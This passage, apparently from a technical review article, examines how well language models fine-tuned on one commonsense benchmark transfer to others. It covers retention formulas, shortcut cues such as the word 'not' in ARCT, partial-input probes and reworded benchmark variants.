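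Applying the retention formula to the untrained scores gives 49% for aNLI, 69% for PIQA and 32% for Social IQA, compared with averages of 53%, 70% and 41% for the cross-trained models. Most of the apparent transfer, and most of the differences between these three columns, were therefore probably there from the start. This would also explain the failed prediction about PIQA. Kejriwal and Shen considered whether PIQA was simply easier, but rejected this because models trained on PIQA and on Social IQA reach similar accuracy on their own benchmarks. For a cross-trained model, though, the relevant accuracy is the one it had before training on either benchmark.

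The comparison is rough because it is between a single model and an ensemble that produce answers differently. A fine-tuned model usually answers through a new layer that starts with random values, so before any training it would be guessing. It may need some training, on almost any multiple-choice questions, to connect that layer to the knowledge already in RoBERTa. This would be elicitation, meaning training that brings out an ability the model already had. If so, training on the other benchmark taught the cross-trained models how to answer multiple-choice questions, but little about physical or social reasoning.

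### Questions that every cross-trained model gets wrong

Kejriwal and Shen also looked at individual questions, and some of the errors are hard to excuse. In one aNLI question, Alice needs a new computer and is upset to leave the store without one. The two possible explanations are that she couldn't find a well-priced computer or that she searched the store for a broken one. The model trained on aNLI got this wrong, while the four trained on other benchmarks got it right. For a Social IQA question about why Alex walked Robin to the execution chamber for her last meal, Kejriwal and Shen were inclined to agree with the models rather than the official answer.

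Kejriwal and Shen then counted the questions that the correctly trained model got right and the other four all got wrong with the same answer. These made up only 4% to 6% of the correctly trained model's right answers. On aNLI and PIQA, they outnumbered the questions on which the four were all wrong but chose different answers. Kejriwal and Shen suggested that this might reflect a "choice bias", a preference for certain options whatever the question. But questions in aNLI and PIQA have only two options, so four wrong models must give the same answer. The other three benchmarks are a fairer test. The last column below assumes that each model picks evenly and independently among the wrong options.

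| Benchmark | All four wrong | All four chose the same answer | Expected from independent picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 934 | 340 (36%) | 4% |
| Social IQA | 163 | 66 (40%) | 12.5% |
| CycIC | 166 | 48 (29%) | 2% |

The models choose the same wrong answers far more often than they would by guessing independently. Choice bias is one possible reason. Another is that one wrong option is often much more plausible than the rest, and all four models started from the same RoBERTa model.

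Shen and Kejriwal (2022), in *Understanding Prior Bias and Choice Paralysis in Transformer-based Language Representation Models*, tested for prior bias by keeping each question's options but replacing its prompt with one from another question, so that none of the options was correct. A model with no bias would choose the originally correct option no more often than chance.

| Benchmark | Chance | Mismatched prompt | Correct prompt (2020 study) |
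|---|---|---|---|
| PIQA | 50% | 72% | 75.6% |
| HellaSwag | 25% | 61% | 83.5% |
| aNLI | 50% | 59% | 81.9% |
| Social IQA | 33% | 40% | 76.9% |

On PIQA, the goal made hardly any difference to performance. On HellaSwag, a model trained on HellaSwag but given the wrong opening did as well as one trained on aNLI and given the right opening.

PIQA's in-category accuracy doesn't seem to come mainly from patterns that only its training questions could teach, because models trained on other benchmarks lose less accuracy on PIQA than on any other test. More likely, one of the two solutions often makes more sense whatever the goal is. For example, most people would choose gluing wine corks into a picture frame over gluing wine bottles into it, even without knowing that the aim is to make a bulletin board. Dataset-specific patterns are a more plausible explanation for HellaSwag, because three of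 the four endings in each question are machine-written and the cross-trained models lose much more accuracy.

The later papers are more cautious about how well a model should transfer. According to the 2020 paper, a model that generalizes "should not experience much performance loss". In the journal version, *An experimental study measuring the generalization of fine‐tuned language representation models*, Shen and Kejriwal (2023) asked only that the loss not be "excessive", "at least in aggregate". In *The Generalization and Robustness of Transformer-Based Language Models on Commonsense Reasoning* (2024), a summary of this research, Shen regretted not having checked whether the findings hold for GPT-style models.

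### Benchmarks as training for other tests

The papers that introduced Social IQA and WinoGrande had reported much better transfer to older, smaller tests. COPA (Choice of Plausible Alternatives) has 1,000 questions about the more likely cause or effect of an event. The Winograd Schema Challenge has 273 sentences with an ambiguous pronoun. In one, councilmen refused demonstrators a permit because "they" feared violence, and the reader has to work out who "they" are. DPR (Definite Pronoun Resolution) has 1,886 somewhat easier sentences of the same kind.

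Sap and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on Social IQA and then on the target task. Compared with training on the target task alone, average accuracy rose from 75.0% to 80.1% on COPA and from 71.2% to 81.7% on DPR. The Winograd sentences have no training set, so BERT was trained on DPR instead, and average accuracy rose from 65.5% to 69.6%. The best runs improved by less than the average, by 2.6 points on COPA and 4.6 on DPR, and results on both tests varied less from run to run. Part of the gain on these two tests therefore came from fewer training runs going badly.

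When Sap and colleagues trained the model first on SWAG, a dataset of similar size, instead of Social IQA, its accuracy on COPA was only 76.2%. They attribute the better result with Social IQA to the social and emotional knowledge in that dataset. They may be right, but Social IQA also has explicit questions, as COPA does, while SWAG items only require predicting the next event in a story.

Sakaguchi and colleagues did a similar experiment with RoBERTa and WinoGrande, and included models with no training on the target at all:

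| Tested on | Target training only | WinoGrande only | WinoGrande, then target |
|---|---|---|---|
| COPA | 86.4% | 84.4% | 90.6% |
| DPR | 91.7% | 92.5% | 93.1% |

By the retention formula, training on WinoGrande keeps 95% of the gain on COPA and slightly over 100% on DPR. The transfer to COPA is striking because its questions are about causes and effects, while the DPR result is less surprising because DPR is close to WinoGrande in form. But the in-category model for COPA was trained on only 400 questions, compared with about 41,000 for WinoGrande, so it wasn't hard to match.

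Differences in training-set size also distort the results for transfer from DPR to WinoGrande. RoBERTa scored 58.9% on WinoGrande when trained on DPR and 79.1% when trained on WinoGrande itself, a retention of only 31%. But training on 640 WinoGrande questions gave 58.6%, and training on 2,558 gave 67.6%. A WinoGrande training set the size of DPR would presumably score between the two, in which case DPR retained at least half of what the same amount of WinoGrande training would have achieved.

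Elazar, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Back to Square One*, objected to treating success on the Winograd sentences after WinoGrande training as evidence of common sense. Their RoBERTa model answered 89.7% of the sentences correctly, but only 79.4% of the groups when every twin in a group had to be correct. It also scored 64.9% when it saw only a fragment such as "because it is too large", where it should have done no better than chance. They argued that no training set can cover all the everyday facts a model would need, so a training set should teach the format of the task and little else. Without fine-tuning, the models they tested did no better than chance under the stricter scoring, and they concluded that much of the apparent ability came from the training questions. RoBERTa's score of 57.5% on WinoGrande without fine-tuning is consistent with this, but its much higher starting scores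 on PIQA and aNLI suggest that the conclusion doesn't extend to every commonsense benchmark.

### Helping target training and replacing it

These experiments mix two claims. Write $A_0$ for accuracy with no training and $A_{both}$ for accuracy after training on the other category and then on the target. The claim that training on another category works without target training is

$$A_{cross} > A_0$$

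while the claim that it helps when added to target training is

$$A_{both} > A_{in}$$

Training on another benchmark can help a model that has seen no examples from the target without helping one that also trains on the target, and the reverse can happen too. If the target has plenty of training questions of its own, the other benchmark may add nothing, even though it would have been useful alone. A model that fails on the target because the format is unfamiliar might still learn the target faster, thanks to its earlier training, once it gets some examples.

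*UNICORN on RAINBOW* (Lourie, Le Bras and colleagues, 2021) is the largest study of the second claim. RAINBOW is a collection of six multiple-choice benchmarks: aNLI, HellaSwag, PIQA, Social IQA, WinoGrande and CosmosQA, which has questions about everyday narratives. Lourie and colleagues trained T5-large on five of them together and then on the sixth alone. They also tried training first on GLUE or SuperGLUE, two general collections of language tasks.

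| Tested on | Target only | GLUE first | SuperGLUE first | Rest of RAINBOW first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| aNLI | 77.8% | 78.5% | 79.1% | 79.5% |
| CosmosQA | 81.9% | 81.4% | 82.2% | 83.2% |
| HellaSwag | 82.8% | 82.3% | 82.5% | 83.0% |
| PIQA | 80.2% | 80.8% | 80.7% | 82.2% |
| Social IQA | 73.8% | 74.3% | 74.6% | 75.5% |
| WinoGrande | 77.0% | 77.7% | 77.6% | 78.7% |

Training on the other commonsense benchmarks improved scores every time, by an average of 1.4 points, and always by more than training on GLUE or SuperGLUE did. This is decent evidence that commonsense benchmarks have something in common that general language tasks lack. However, Lourie and colleagues point out that T5's original training had already included GLUE and SuperGLUE, so only RAINBOW was new to it.

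The order of training mattered too. Mixing all six benchmarks in a single round made T5 worse on three of them and lowered its WinoGrande score from 77.0% to 72.1%.

Gains were larger when target questions were scarce. On CommonsenseQA, a model also trained on RAINBOW needed about 5,000 of its questions to match a model trained without RAINBOW on about 10,000. This reduction was greater for larger models. Unicorn, an 11-billion-parameter T5 trained this way, set records on eight benchmarks. Its scores on aNLI, HellaSwag, PIQA and Social IQA are identical to those Kejriwal and Shen listed as the state of the art, so the leaderboard results that prompted their doubts seem to have come from a model trained on several commonsense benchmarks at once.

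The RAINBOW results don't contradict Kejriwal and Shen's matrix, because every model in the RAINBOW comparison was trained on the benchmark it was tested on. For T5, adding the other five benchmarks to training raised its HellaSwag score by only 0.2 points over training on HellaSwag alone. In Kejriwal and Shen's experiment, a RoBERTa model trained only on aNLI reached 61.1% on HellaSwag, far above the 25% expected from guessing.

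### What changes along with the reasoning

Moving from PIQA to Social IQA replaces physical knowledge with social knowledge, but it also adds a third answer option, replaces a bare goal with a story and a question, and brings in different writers and source material. The types of reasoning may also overlap more than the benchmarks' names suggest. Social IQA questions often ask why someone did something, which requires much the same inference to an explanation that aNLI is supposed to test. COM2SENSE avoids many of these problems by putting every statement in the same true-or-false form.

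The number of options probably matters less than one might expect. A model trained on aNLI and one trained on HellaSwag did about equally well on PIQA (70.2% and 69.9%), though only aNLI shares PIQA's two-option format.

Transfer can improve when the training and test questions draw on the same source material. *Knowledge-driven Data Construction for Zero-shot Evaluation in Commonsense Question Answering* generated training questions from databases of everyday facts and tested RoBERTa on benchmarks it hadn't trained on. RoBERTa scored 63.1% on Social IQA after training on questions made from ATOMIC, the database from which Social IQA's builders drew their situations. It scored 54.8% after training on questions made from a different group of databases. On aNLI, PIQA and WinoGrande, the two training sets produced scores within a point of each other.

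They also varied the form of the training while keeping the facts the same. When RoBERTa learned the ATOMIC material as plain sentences with words to fill in, it scored 53.9% on Social IQA, 9 points lower than when it learned to pick the right answer over wrong ones. On CommonsenseQA the gap was 20 points. The wrong answers also carry information, so format isn't the only difference. Still, a model can have the relevant facts in its training data and fail to benefit from them.

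Ma, Ilievski and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Strategies for Generalizable Commonsense Reasoning with Pre-trained Models*, studied how much fine-tuning depends on specific answers, using ProtoQA, a benchmark of open questions about typical situations. Accuracy dropped sharply when they removed every training question whose answers shared words with the test answers. The smaller training set didn't cause the drop, because accuracy held up when they kept a similar number of training questions chosen for their resemblance to the test questions. One model had learned "cauliflower" as a vegetable that people like to steam, and correctly gave it again when asked for a vegetable as large as your head. A cross-benchmark test removes most such overlap, so some of the drop in accuracy between benchmarks may come from the loss of familiar answers.

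More recent work on large language models, mostly outside common sense, shows how much a change of format alone can hurt performance. *SATQuest* (2025) reports that a model trained on logic problems in mathematical notation barely improved on logically equivalent problems told as stories or written in a machine-readable format. *Omni-Thinker* (2025) compared two models trained on the same multiple-choice questions, one to write out its answer in full and the other to give only a letter. On free-form questions from a demanding exam benchmark, the first scored 51% and the second 41%. *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training* (2026) found that models often fail a question in one format after solving it in another. Kejriwal and Shen's benchmarks are all multiple choice, so differences in format probably hurt their models less, though they must have had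 some effect.

Even the balance of answers in the training data can greatly affect transfer. In *Latent Traits and Cross-Task Transfer*, Krishna, Naik and colleagues (2025) built a transfer matrix for Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model from Meta. They included results for the model before fine-tuning, which Kejriwal and Shen left out. The untrained model correctly judged 51.5% of film reviews as positive or negative. After training on product reviews from the Indian retailer Flipkart, about a fifth of them negative, it got 77.2% right. When they raised the share of negative reviews to half and trained the model again, its accuracy on the film reviews was only 57.8%, although the task and type of text were the same. More than three-quarters of the gain from transfer was lost.

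## Checking whether shortcuts explain the failures

Kejriwal and Shen thought dataset bias was the most likely cause of the losses in their matrix, but they didn't identify a specific bias that would explain those losses. Missing knowledge, an unfamiliar format or a small training set can also lower cross-category accuracy. To attribute a loss to a shortcut, a researcher has to show that the model uses the shortcut and that it stops working in the new category. Several studies provide good evidence that models use shortcuts on commonsense benchmarks, but the evidence that these shortcuts explain failed transfer is much weaker.

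### A shortcut built on the word "not"

The best-documented case is ARCT, the Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task. Each item gives a claim, a reason for it, and two possible warrants, which are assumptions connecting the reason to the claim. In one item, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The right warrant is that other search engines don't redirect to Google, and the wrong one is that they all do, which would turn the reason into an argument against the claim.

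In *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, Niven and Kao (2019) fine-tuned BERT on 1,210 of these items. The best of 20 runs scored 77%, three points below untrained people. That score seemed too high for a model with so little of the necessary background knowledge, and they found that correct warrants contained "not" more often than incorrect ones.

They described such cues with three measures. A cue's applicability, $\alpha$, is the number of items in which it appears in one warrant but not the other. Its productivity, $\pi$, is the share of those items in which the warrant containing the cue is right. Its coverage, $\xi$, is applicability divided by the total number of items. Across the whole dataset, "not" had a productivity of 61% and a coverage of 64%.

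If a model picks the warrant with the cue whenever it can and guesses on all other items, its expected accuracy is

$$c + \xi(\pi - c)$$

where $c$ is chance. For "not" this comes to 57%, well short of 77%. The word was also less useful on the test items, where its productivity was only 52%, than on the training items, where it was 65%. BERT must therefore have used other cues as well. Niven and Kao found weaker ones in common words such as "is", "do" and "are", and strong ones in phrases such as "will not".

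The formula also shows how a shortcut can cause transfer to fail. Suppose a model has learned only the rule about "not" and is tested on a new category. Its score depends on the cue's coverage and productivity in that category. If "not" appears equally often in right and wrong answers, the model drops to chance, and if "not" mostly marks wrong answers, it does worse than chance. But if the cue works as well as before, the rule transfers in full, even though the model does no reasoning in either category.

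Niven and Kao retrained BERT on the warrants alone to find out how much of its score came from cues. The best run reached 71%. Adding the reasons raised the best score by four points and adding the claims raised it by two, so they concluded that cues explained BERT's entire 77% score. Adding up gains between best runs is unreliable, though, because the median score fell from 67.5% with warrants alone to 57.4% with the reasons added and 50.3% with the claims added.

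Their other test is more convincing. They copied each item, negated its claim and swapped the right and wrong warrants, so that every warrant was right once and wrong once. Any rule that uses only the warrants must score 50% on this mirrored set. BERT's median was 50.5% and its best run 53.3%. If BERT had learned something about arguments as well as shortcuts, it should have stayed clearly above chance.

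### Shortcut probes on four benchmarks

*Shortcutted Commonsense* (Branco, Branco and colleagues, 2021) ran shortcut probes and a transfer test on the same type of model, so its results can show whether signs of shortcuts predict poor transfer. It used PIQA, CommonsenseQA, the mirrored version of ARCT, and the harder part of ARC, a set of multiple-choice questions from school science exams. It used RoBERTa-large as the main model and repeated most of the probes on COMET(BART), a language model with extra training on a database of everyday facts.

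The first probe, a partial-input test, removes part of each question, retrains the model on what is left and measures its accuracy. High accuracy suggests that the benchmark doesn't require the full reasoning. The last column gives the share of RoBERTa's gain over chance that remained after the removal, calculated from the published accuracies.

| Benchmark | Chance | Full question | Part removed | Accuracy without it | Gain kept |
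|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARCT | 50% | 83.1% | Reason | 78.5% | 86% |
| PIQA | 50% | 79.5% | Goal | 73.5% | 80% |
| ARC | 25% | 43.5% | Question | 24.5% | None |
| CommonsenseQA | 20% | 73.8% | Question | 21.8% | 3% |

COMET(BART) gave similar results except on ARC, where it scored 34.4% without the question and 42.2% with it.

When Branco and colleagues deleted the claim from ARCT items instead of the reason, accuracy was exactly 50%, as it had to be, because mirroring pairs the same reason and warrants with both answers. Mirroring doesn't balance the combination of claim and warrant in this way, but using that combination isn't necessarily a shortcut. Someone who reads that Google is not a harmful monopoly can probably tell which of the two warrants supports this claim without seeing the reason.

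For the second probe, a program replaced words with close synonyms until the model changed its answer or no acceptable replacements remained. On one ARC question, replacing only "ability" with "capacity" in a wrong option changed the model's answer.

| Benchmark | Chance | Before | After word changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARCT | 50% | 83.1% | 47.6% |
| PIQA | 50% | 79.5% | 30.6% |
| ARC | 25% | 43.5% | 15.7% |
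| CommonsenseQA | 20% | 73.8% | 53.6% |

CommonsenseQA again comes out best. Scores can fall below chance because the program searches for the most damaging change, so a model that reasons soundly but with little confidence would also lose many points. CommonsenseQA's options are often a word or two long, which may give the program less text to alter. Branco and colleagues also allowed larger changes in sentence meaning than earlier research had recommended (a minimum similarity of 0.9 rather than 0.98), so the correct answers to some of the altered questions may have changed.

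Memorisation doesn't explain the results. Branco and colleagues searched the models' original training text for strings of words from the test questions and found matches for 13% of PIQA, 5% of CommonsenseQA, 1% of ARC and none of ARCT. When they left out the matching questions, RoBERTa's accuracy changed by 0.6 points at most.

Finally, Branco and colleagues looked for the shortcuts themselves, using Niven and Kao's measures on single words and word pairs, and found no strong ones. In the mirrored ARCT, "not" had a productivity of exactly 50%. The most productive of ARC's common words was "and", at 41% against a chance of 25%, but its coverage was only 6%, so using it would improve on random guessing by about one percentage point. In PIQA, the word with the widest coverage, "a", would add 0.2 points. They suggest that the models may use combinations of words or other features that these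 measures miss. That may be true, but their evidence for shortcuts remains indirect.

Combinations of words can work as shortcuts. Pacchiardi, Cheke and colleagues (2024), in *Leaving the Barn Door Open for Clever Hans*, trained simple statistical classifiers on the words and word pairs in 19 newer benchmarks. The classifiers predicted the answers well on some benchmarks and did no better than chance on others. Because a model may not use a shortcut that is available, Pacchiardi and colleagues then checked whether large language models were more accurate on the questions that a classifier had got right. Some were, but the pattern was inconsistent, and the researchers call their evidence inconclusive.

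### Do the probes predict transfer?

Branco and colleagues reasoned that the more a model depends on cues from its training set, the worse it should do on other benchmarks, where those cues are absent. Their transfer matrix for RoBERTa-large is below, with retention added in brackets.

| Trained on | ARCT | ARC | PIQA | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARCT | 83.1% | 31.0% (32%) | 57.1% (24%) | 29.3% (17%) |
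| ARC | 58.9% (27%) | 43.5% | 62.7% (43%) | 34.3% (27%) |
| PIQA | 59.7% (29%) | 23.0% (−11%) | 79.5% | 55.2% (65%) |
| CommonsenseQA | 62.7% (38%) | 38.4% (72%) | 68.7% (63%) | 73.8% |

CommonsenseQA fits the prediction. The probes found little sign of shortcuts in it, and training on it gave the best cross-category accuracy on each of the other three benchmarks. ARCT fits too, since models kept the most accuracy on it in the partial-input test and it was the worst training source on average.

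PIQA doesn't fit the shortcut explanation. It looked almost as prone to shortcuts as ARCT in the probes, yet a model trained on it scored 55.2% on CommonsenseQA. Guessing gives 20%, and models trained on the other two datasets scored 29.3% and 34.3%. Retention was 65%, about the same as from CommonsenseQA to PIQA. Branco and colleagues mention this result but still read the matrix as support for their account.

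The PIQA-trained model must have used the questions to reach 55.2%, rather than just choosing options that look plausible on their own. RoBERTa trained on CommonsenseQA's options without the questions got only 21.8%, so the options alone seem to give very little indication of which answer is correct. The PIQA-trained model may still have used the questions crudely, for example by matching related words.

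Training-set size explains part of the matrix about as well as shortcuts do. PIQA has about 16,000 training questions and CommonsenseQA nearly 10,000, compared with 2,420 for ARCT and 1,119 for ARC. The two large benchmarks transfer well to each other, and the two small ones transfer poorly to both. Size doesn't explain why training on PIQA failed to transfer to ARC, where the score of 23.0% was close to the 25% expected from guessing.

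Retention may also mostly reflect RoBERTa's knowledge from before fine-tuning, as it probably did in the five-benchmark matrix. The model trained on CommonsenseQA scored 68.7% on PIQA, only a point above RoBERTa-large with no fine-tuning, so training on CommonsenseQA may have contributed almost nothing to its apparently excellent transfer.

Poor transfer is therefore weak evidence of shortcuts. Good transfer is only weak evidence against them, because two datasets can share artifacts (patterns left by the way people or programs made the data). BERT did beat chance on the mirrored test when Niven and Kao also trained it on negated items, and they attribute this to patterns, shared by the training and test items, that link claims to warrants. Similarly, if two benchmarks both have machine-written wrong answers, a model could transfer between them by learning to recognise machine-written text.

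### What a partial-input test can show

The PIQA result is less surprising if a model can learn a shortcut without depending on it. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) tested this on natural language inference in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*. In this task, a model judges whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it or does neither. On SNLI, a large dataset of such pairs, RoBERTa-base scored 70% given only the second sentence and 91% given both.

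They then took pairs that a simple or partial-input model had labelled correctly and rewrote the first sentence so that the right label changed. In one pair, the first sentence has a girl walking an ox through a green field and the second has a girl riding her ox in a desert, which is a contradiction. The edited first sentence has her sitting on the ox as it crosses the Sahara, so the second sentence now follows. The edit doesn't change the input to a model that gets only the second sentence. Without further training, the full model was right on 73% of the 300 edited pairs on average. Its accuracy was lowest, at 42%, when the edit turned a neutral pair into one where the second sentence follows.

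Srikanth and Rudinger conclude that a high partial-input score shows only that a model could ignore the context. Similar edits to PIQA would keep both solutions and change the goal so that the other solution becomes correct. This would be more informative than giving the model an unrelated goal, as Shen and Kejriwal did, because the question would still have a correct answer.

A low score on a partial-input test doesn't rule out shortcuts either, which matters for CommonsenseQA. In *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) show this with an artificial dataset. They added one code word to the first sentence of each SNLI pair and another to the second, so that the two words together revealed the label but neither did alone. A partial-input test misses this shortcut, but a model that sees both sentences can use it to get a perfect score without understanding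 either.

They found a milder version of the problem in the real SNLI data. Given only the second sentence, BERT scored 70.1%. Adding just the last noun of the first sentence raised its score to 74.6%. For instance, "camera" helped BERT classify a sentence about a crying boy as a contradiction, apparently because children near cameras tend to be smiling in the training data.

CommonsenseQA could contain cues of this kind, which link a word in the question to a word in the answer. The partial-input test would miss them, and so would Branco and colleagues' search for lexical cues, which covered only the answer options. Geva and colleagues found that models learn the habits of CommonsenseQA's writers, which is direct evidence that the dataset contains shortcuts. CommonsenseQA may have transferred well because it covers a wide range of everyday subjects, as Branco and colleagues point out, rather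 than because it has fewer shortcuts.

### Is ruling out absurd answers a shortcut?

*CODAH* (Chen, D'Arcy and colleagues, 2019) argues that a model may be using common sense even when it answers without reading the question. The paper's benchmark has 2,801 sentence-completion questions, mostly from computer science students, who earned extra credit for any that fooled a BERT model. Each question has four options. BERT scored 67.5% on full questions and 52.2% on the options alone. GPT-1, OpenAI's first GPT model, scored 62.3% and 53.4%.

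Chen and colleagues accept that artifacts may be partly responsible. But they also found many options that a person would use common sense to reject, even without knowing the question, such as one in which a man phones his mother to tell her that he doesn't have his phone.

Tests on models without fine-tuning support them, at least for PIQA. *A Systematic Investigation of Commonsense Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Li, Kuncoro and colleagues, 2021) tested Google DeepMind's Gopher with and without the question, taking the option whose text the model gave the highest probability as its answer. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues, 2025) did much the same with Google's Gemma 3 12B.

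| Benchmark | Chance | Gopher, options only | Gopher, full question | Gemma 3, options only | Gemma 3, full question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIQA | 50% | 73.2% | 80.5% | 77.1% | 86.4% |
| HellaSwag | 25% | 57.0% | 79.1% | 64.6% | 79.2% |
| WinoGrande | 50% | 50.8% | 71.1% | 49.8% | 58.9% |
| Social IQA | 33.3% | 36.3% | 50.2% | – | – |

Without the goal, Gopher did as well on PIQA as Branco and colleagues' RoBERTa, which had been trained on PIQA's solutions. A model trained only on ordinary text can therefore detect whatever distinguishes right solutions from wrong ones, and this could well be useful on other benchmarks.

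HellaSwag is harder to defend. Chizhov and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash to check its 10,042 validation questions, and it flagged an utterly implausible wrong ending in 85% of them. One such ending offers a choice of "vinyl, vinyl, vinyl, or vinyl" for a car seat. Gemini also found language errors in the wrong endings of 69% of the questions, compared with 24% for the right endings. Chizhov and colleagues then tested ten models with the question removed. About 68% of predictions stayed the same, including many wrong ones, and all ten models could answer 18% of the questions from the endings alone.

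They argue that a wrong option should be wrong because of the question, and that a model should not score points for spotting nonsense in the option itself. This seems right as a standard for benchmarks, though it doesn't refute Chen and colleagues. Spotting nonsense can be part of common sense without being the reasoning the benchmark is supposed to measure. PIQA's name implies a test of physical reasoning about how to reach a goal, and a model that never sees the goal can't reason about how to reach it.

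Bad grammar is not the whole explanation either. On the English part of Global PIQA, a newer benchmark with far fewer language errors, Gemma 3 still scored 79.7% without the goal and 84.6% with it. That part has only 100 questions, so the exact figures are uncertain.

Transfer can test Chen and colleagues' argument, because an options-only model that has learned to recognise absurdity in general should do well on another benchmark's options. The closest existing result is discouraging. BERT trained on full SWAG questions, which have the same format as CODAH's, scored 41.3% on full CODAH questions, 11 points lower than BERT trained on CODAH's options alone. But this comparison puts the SWAG-trained model at a disadvantage, because students wrote CODAH's questions to fool a BERT model trained on SWAG.

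### What fine-tuning picks up

In their ProtoQA experiment, Ma and colleagues removed training questions that shared answer words with the test. They repeated the experiment with two other training methods that change less of the model. Prefix-tuning leaves the original model unchanged and adds a small set of trainable values to each layer. Autoprompt changes nothing inside the model and searches for words to add to the question that improve its answers.

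Removing the shared answer words hurt fine-tuning most, prefix-tuning less, and Autoprompt hardly at all. Ma and colleagues infer that fine-tuning teaches both the content and the format of the task, while Autoprompt teaches little more than the format. Autoprompt would then be a way of eliciting knowledge the model already has. Autoprompt was less accurate than the other two methods on the full ProtoQA data, so the content that fine-tuning picked up was useful.

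In a second benchmark, CommonGen, the model has to write a sentence that uses a given set of words. Ma and colleagues also controlled for the amount of training data here, by comparing a training set that had little overlap with the test words against a random set of equal size. Fine-tuned BART, a language model from Facebook, scored 31.5 with the low-overlap set and 34.1 with the random set, on a scale that measures similarity to human-written sentences. With prefix-tuning, the scores were 32.8 and 33.4. If training content that resembles the test raises scores this much within one benchmark, its absence should cause some of the loss between benchmarks, even if the model learned no misleading rule.

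Ma and colleagues also made small changes to 30 ProtoQA questions so that they had different answers but needed the same reasoning. After fine-tuning, 54.8% of BART's answers to the original questions were right, compared with 42.3% for the new ones, and 44.7% of its answers were the same for both. They took this as a sign that the model was retrieving answers from its training set. But the Autoprompt version, which should have retained hardly any of those answers, dropped by about as much, from 43.7% to 30.9%, and repeated 38.1% of its answers, so retrieval can't be the main reason for the drop. The new questions were probably harder, as Ma and colleagues also suggest, because they are about things that people rarely write about.

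### Rewording the question

More recent studies test large language models without fine-tuning them, by changing the wording of benchmark questions while trying to keep the knowledge they require the same. *WinoWhat* is a rewritten version of WinoGrande's validation set in which the blank always comes at the end of the sentence. Five language models proposed rewrites, and the researchers chose the best one for each sentence and corrected 433 of them by hand. All the models they tested did worse on the new version:

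| Model | Original WinoGrande | Reworded |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 69% | 58% |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 78% | 70% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 74% | 68% |
| OPT 66B | 69% | 58% |

The researchers also sorted the questions into physical, social, numerical, spatial and temporal knowledge, and found failures in all five categories across the models. Memorisation seems to have played little part, since Pythia 12B's score fell from 63% to 52% even though its training text contained none of the validation sentences.

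The study presents this as evidence that models rely on artifacts or memorisation instead of reasoning. However, the scoring method changed along with the wording. For the original sentences, the researchers filled the blank with each option in turn and compared the probabilities the model gave the words that followed, which are the same for both options. In the reworded sentences, nothing follows the blank, so they compared the probabilities of the options themselves. This favours short or common options, whatever the sentence is about. The researchers acknowledge the problem and propose a third version, reworded but with the blank left in the middle, that would separate the effect of the wording from that of the scoring.

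*HellaSwag-Pro* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses a wider range of changes. It starts from 1,600 questions, half in English and half in Chinese, with seven variants of each. One restates the situation in different words. Three others ask which situation led to an outcome, why someone acted as they did, or what order the sentences go in. A fifth changes the situation so that a different ending fits, and a sixth asks what a person will not do. The last changes the situation so that none of the four endings fits, and adds "none of the above" as a fifth option.

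People scored 96.0% on the originals and 96.9% on the variants. Of the 41 models tested, OpenAI's GPT-4o was the most accurate on the variants, but its score still fell from 90.0% to 76.1%. Llama 3 70B fell from 69.1% to 45.0%. Li and colleagues conclude that the models do not truly understand the knowledge involved.

Models had little trouble with plain restatement, the only variant that keeps the task the same. This makes it more likely that the change in scoring contributed to the drop in *WinoWhat*. Negation was the hardest variant, with an average accuracy of 9%, far below the 25% expected from guessing. A model can score that low only by systematically choosing wrong options, presumably because it picks what the person would do and ignores the "not". For the open models, Li and colleagues again took the most probable option as the answer. A sentence saying that a weightlifter will not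 do something absurd is true but improbable as text, because people rarely write such things.

Prompting recovered much of the loss. Open models trained mainly on English averaged 41% accuracy on the variants. Their average rose to 64% when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning in English and included three worked examples, but fell to 31% when the prompt made the same request without examples. Since the examples helped, unfamiliarity with the format probably accounts for a good part of the original drop, and the models must already have had much of the knowledge they needed.

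### Separating shortcuts from other causes

A shortcut, a gap in knowledge and an unfamiliar format can produce the same low score in a transfer matrix, but changing the questions affects each kind of failure differently. The table shows how each change should affect a model that fails for only one of these reasons.

| Change | Shortcut | Missing knowledge | Unfamiliar format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit questions from the training category so that the cue points to the wrong answer | Accuracy falls sharply | Little change | Little change |
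| Add the necessary fact to each question in the new category | Little change | Accuracy recovers | Little change |
| Rewrite the new questions in the training format | Little change | Little change | Accuracy recovers |

Each of these needs its own control. An added fact may create a new shortcut by sharing words with the right answer, so some questions should get a related but useless fact. Rewriting should not change the scoring method. On true-or-false benchmarks, the researcher should also check that the cutoff between "true" and "false" hasn't shifted, as it may have in COM2SENSE.

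Autoprompt could give another estimate of the effect of format. If it teaches a model the format of the new category but none of the content, any improvement over the cross-trained model's score should come from the format. Autoprompt isn't reliable enough to use alone, because it produced no meaningful sentences on CommonGen.

A partial-input model can stand in for a cue that nobody has identified. Branco and colleagues' PIQA-trained model beat the CommonsenseQA-trained one on PIQA by 10.8 points. If artifacts in the solutions produced that lead, it should be concentrated among the questions that a solutions-only model gets right and mostly disappear on those it gets wrong. The solutions-only model would get about 490 of PIQA's 1,838 development questions wrong, enough to detect a difference of six or seven points. However, models trained on the same questions tend to make the same mistakes,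 so the PIQA-trained model would look worse on those 490 even without artifacts. Editing the goals, as Srikanth and Rudinger edited their sentences, would avoid this, but people would have to write several hundred new questions.

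## Training large language models on one type of reasoning

Researchers have since run similar tests on language models with billions of parameters. These models can answer many of the test questions before the extra training starts, so the natural baseline is the untrained score $A_0$ instead of chance:

$$\text{retention from the untrained score} = \frac{A_{cross} - A_0}{A_{in} - A_0}$$

This is the share of the in-category improvement that a model also gets from training on another category. It doesn't show what the improvement consists of, which has turned out to be harder to determine.

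### Deduction, induction and abduction

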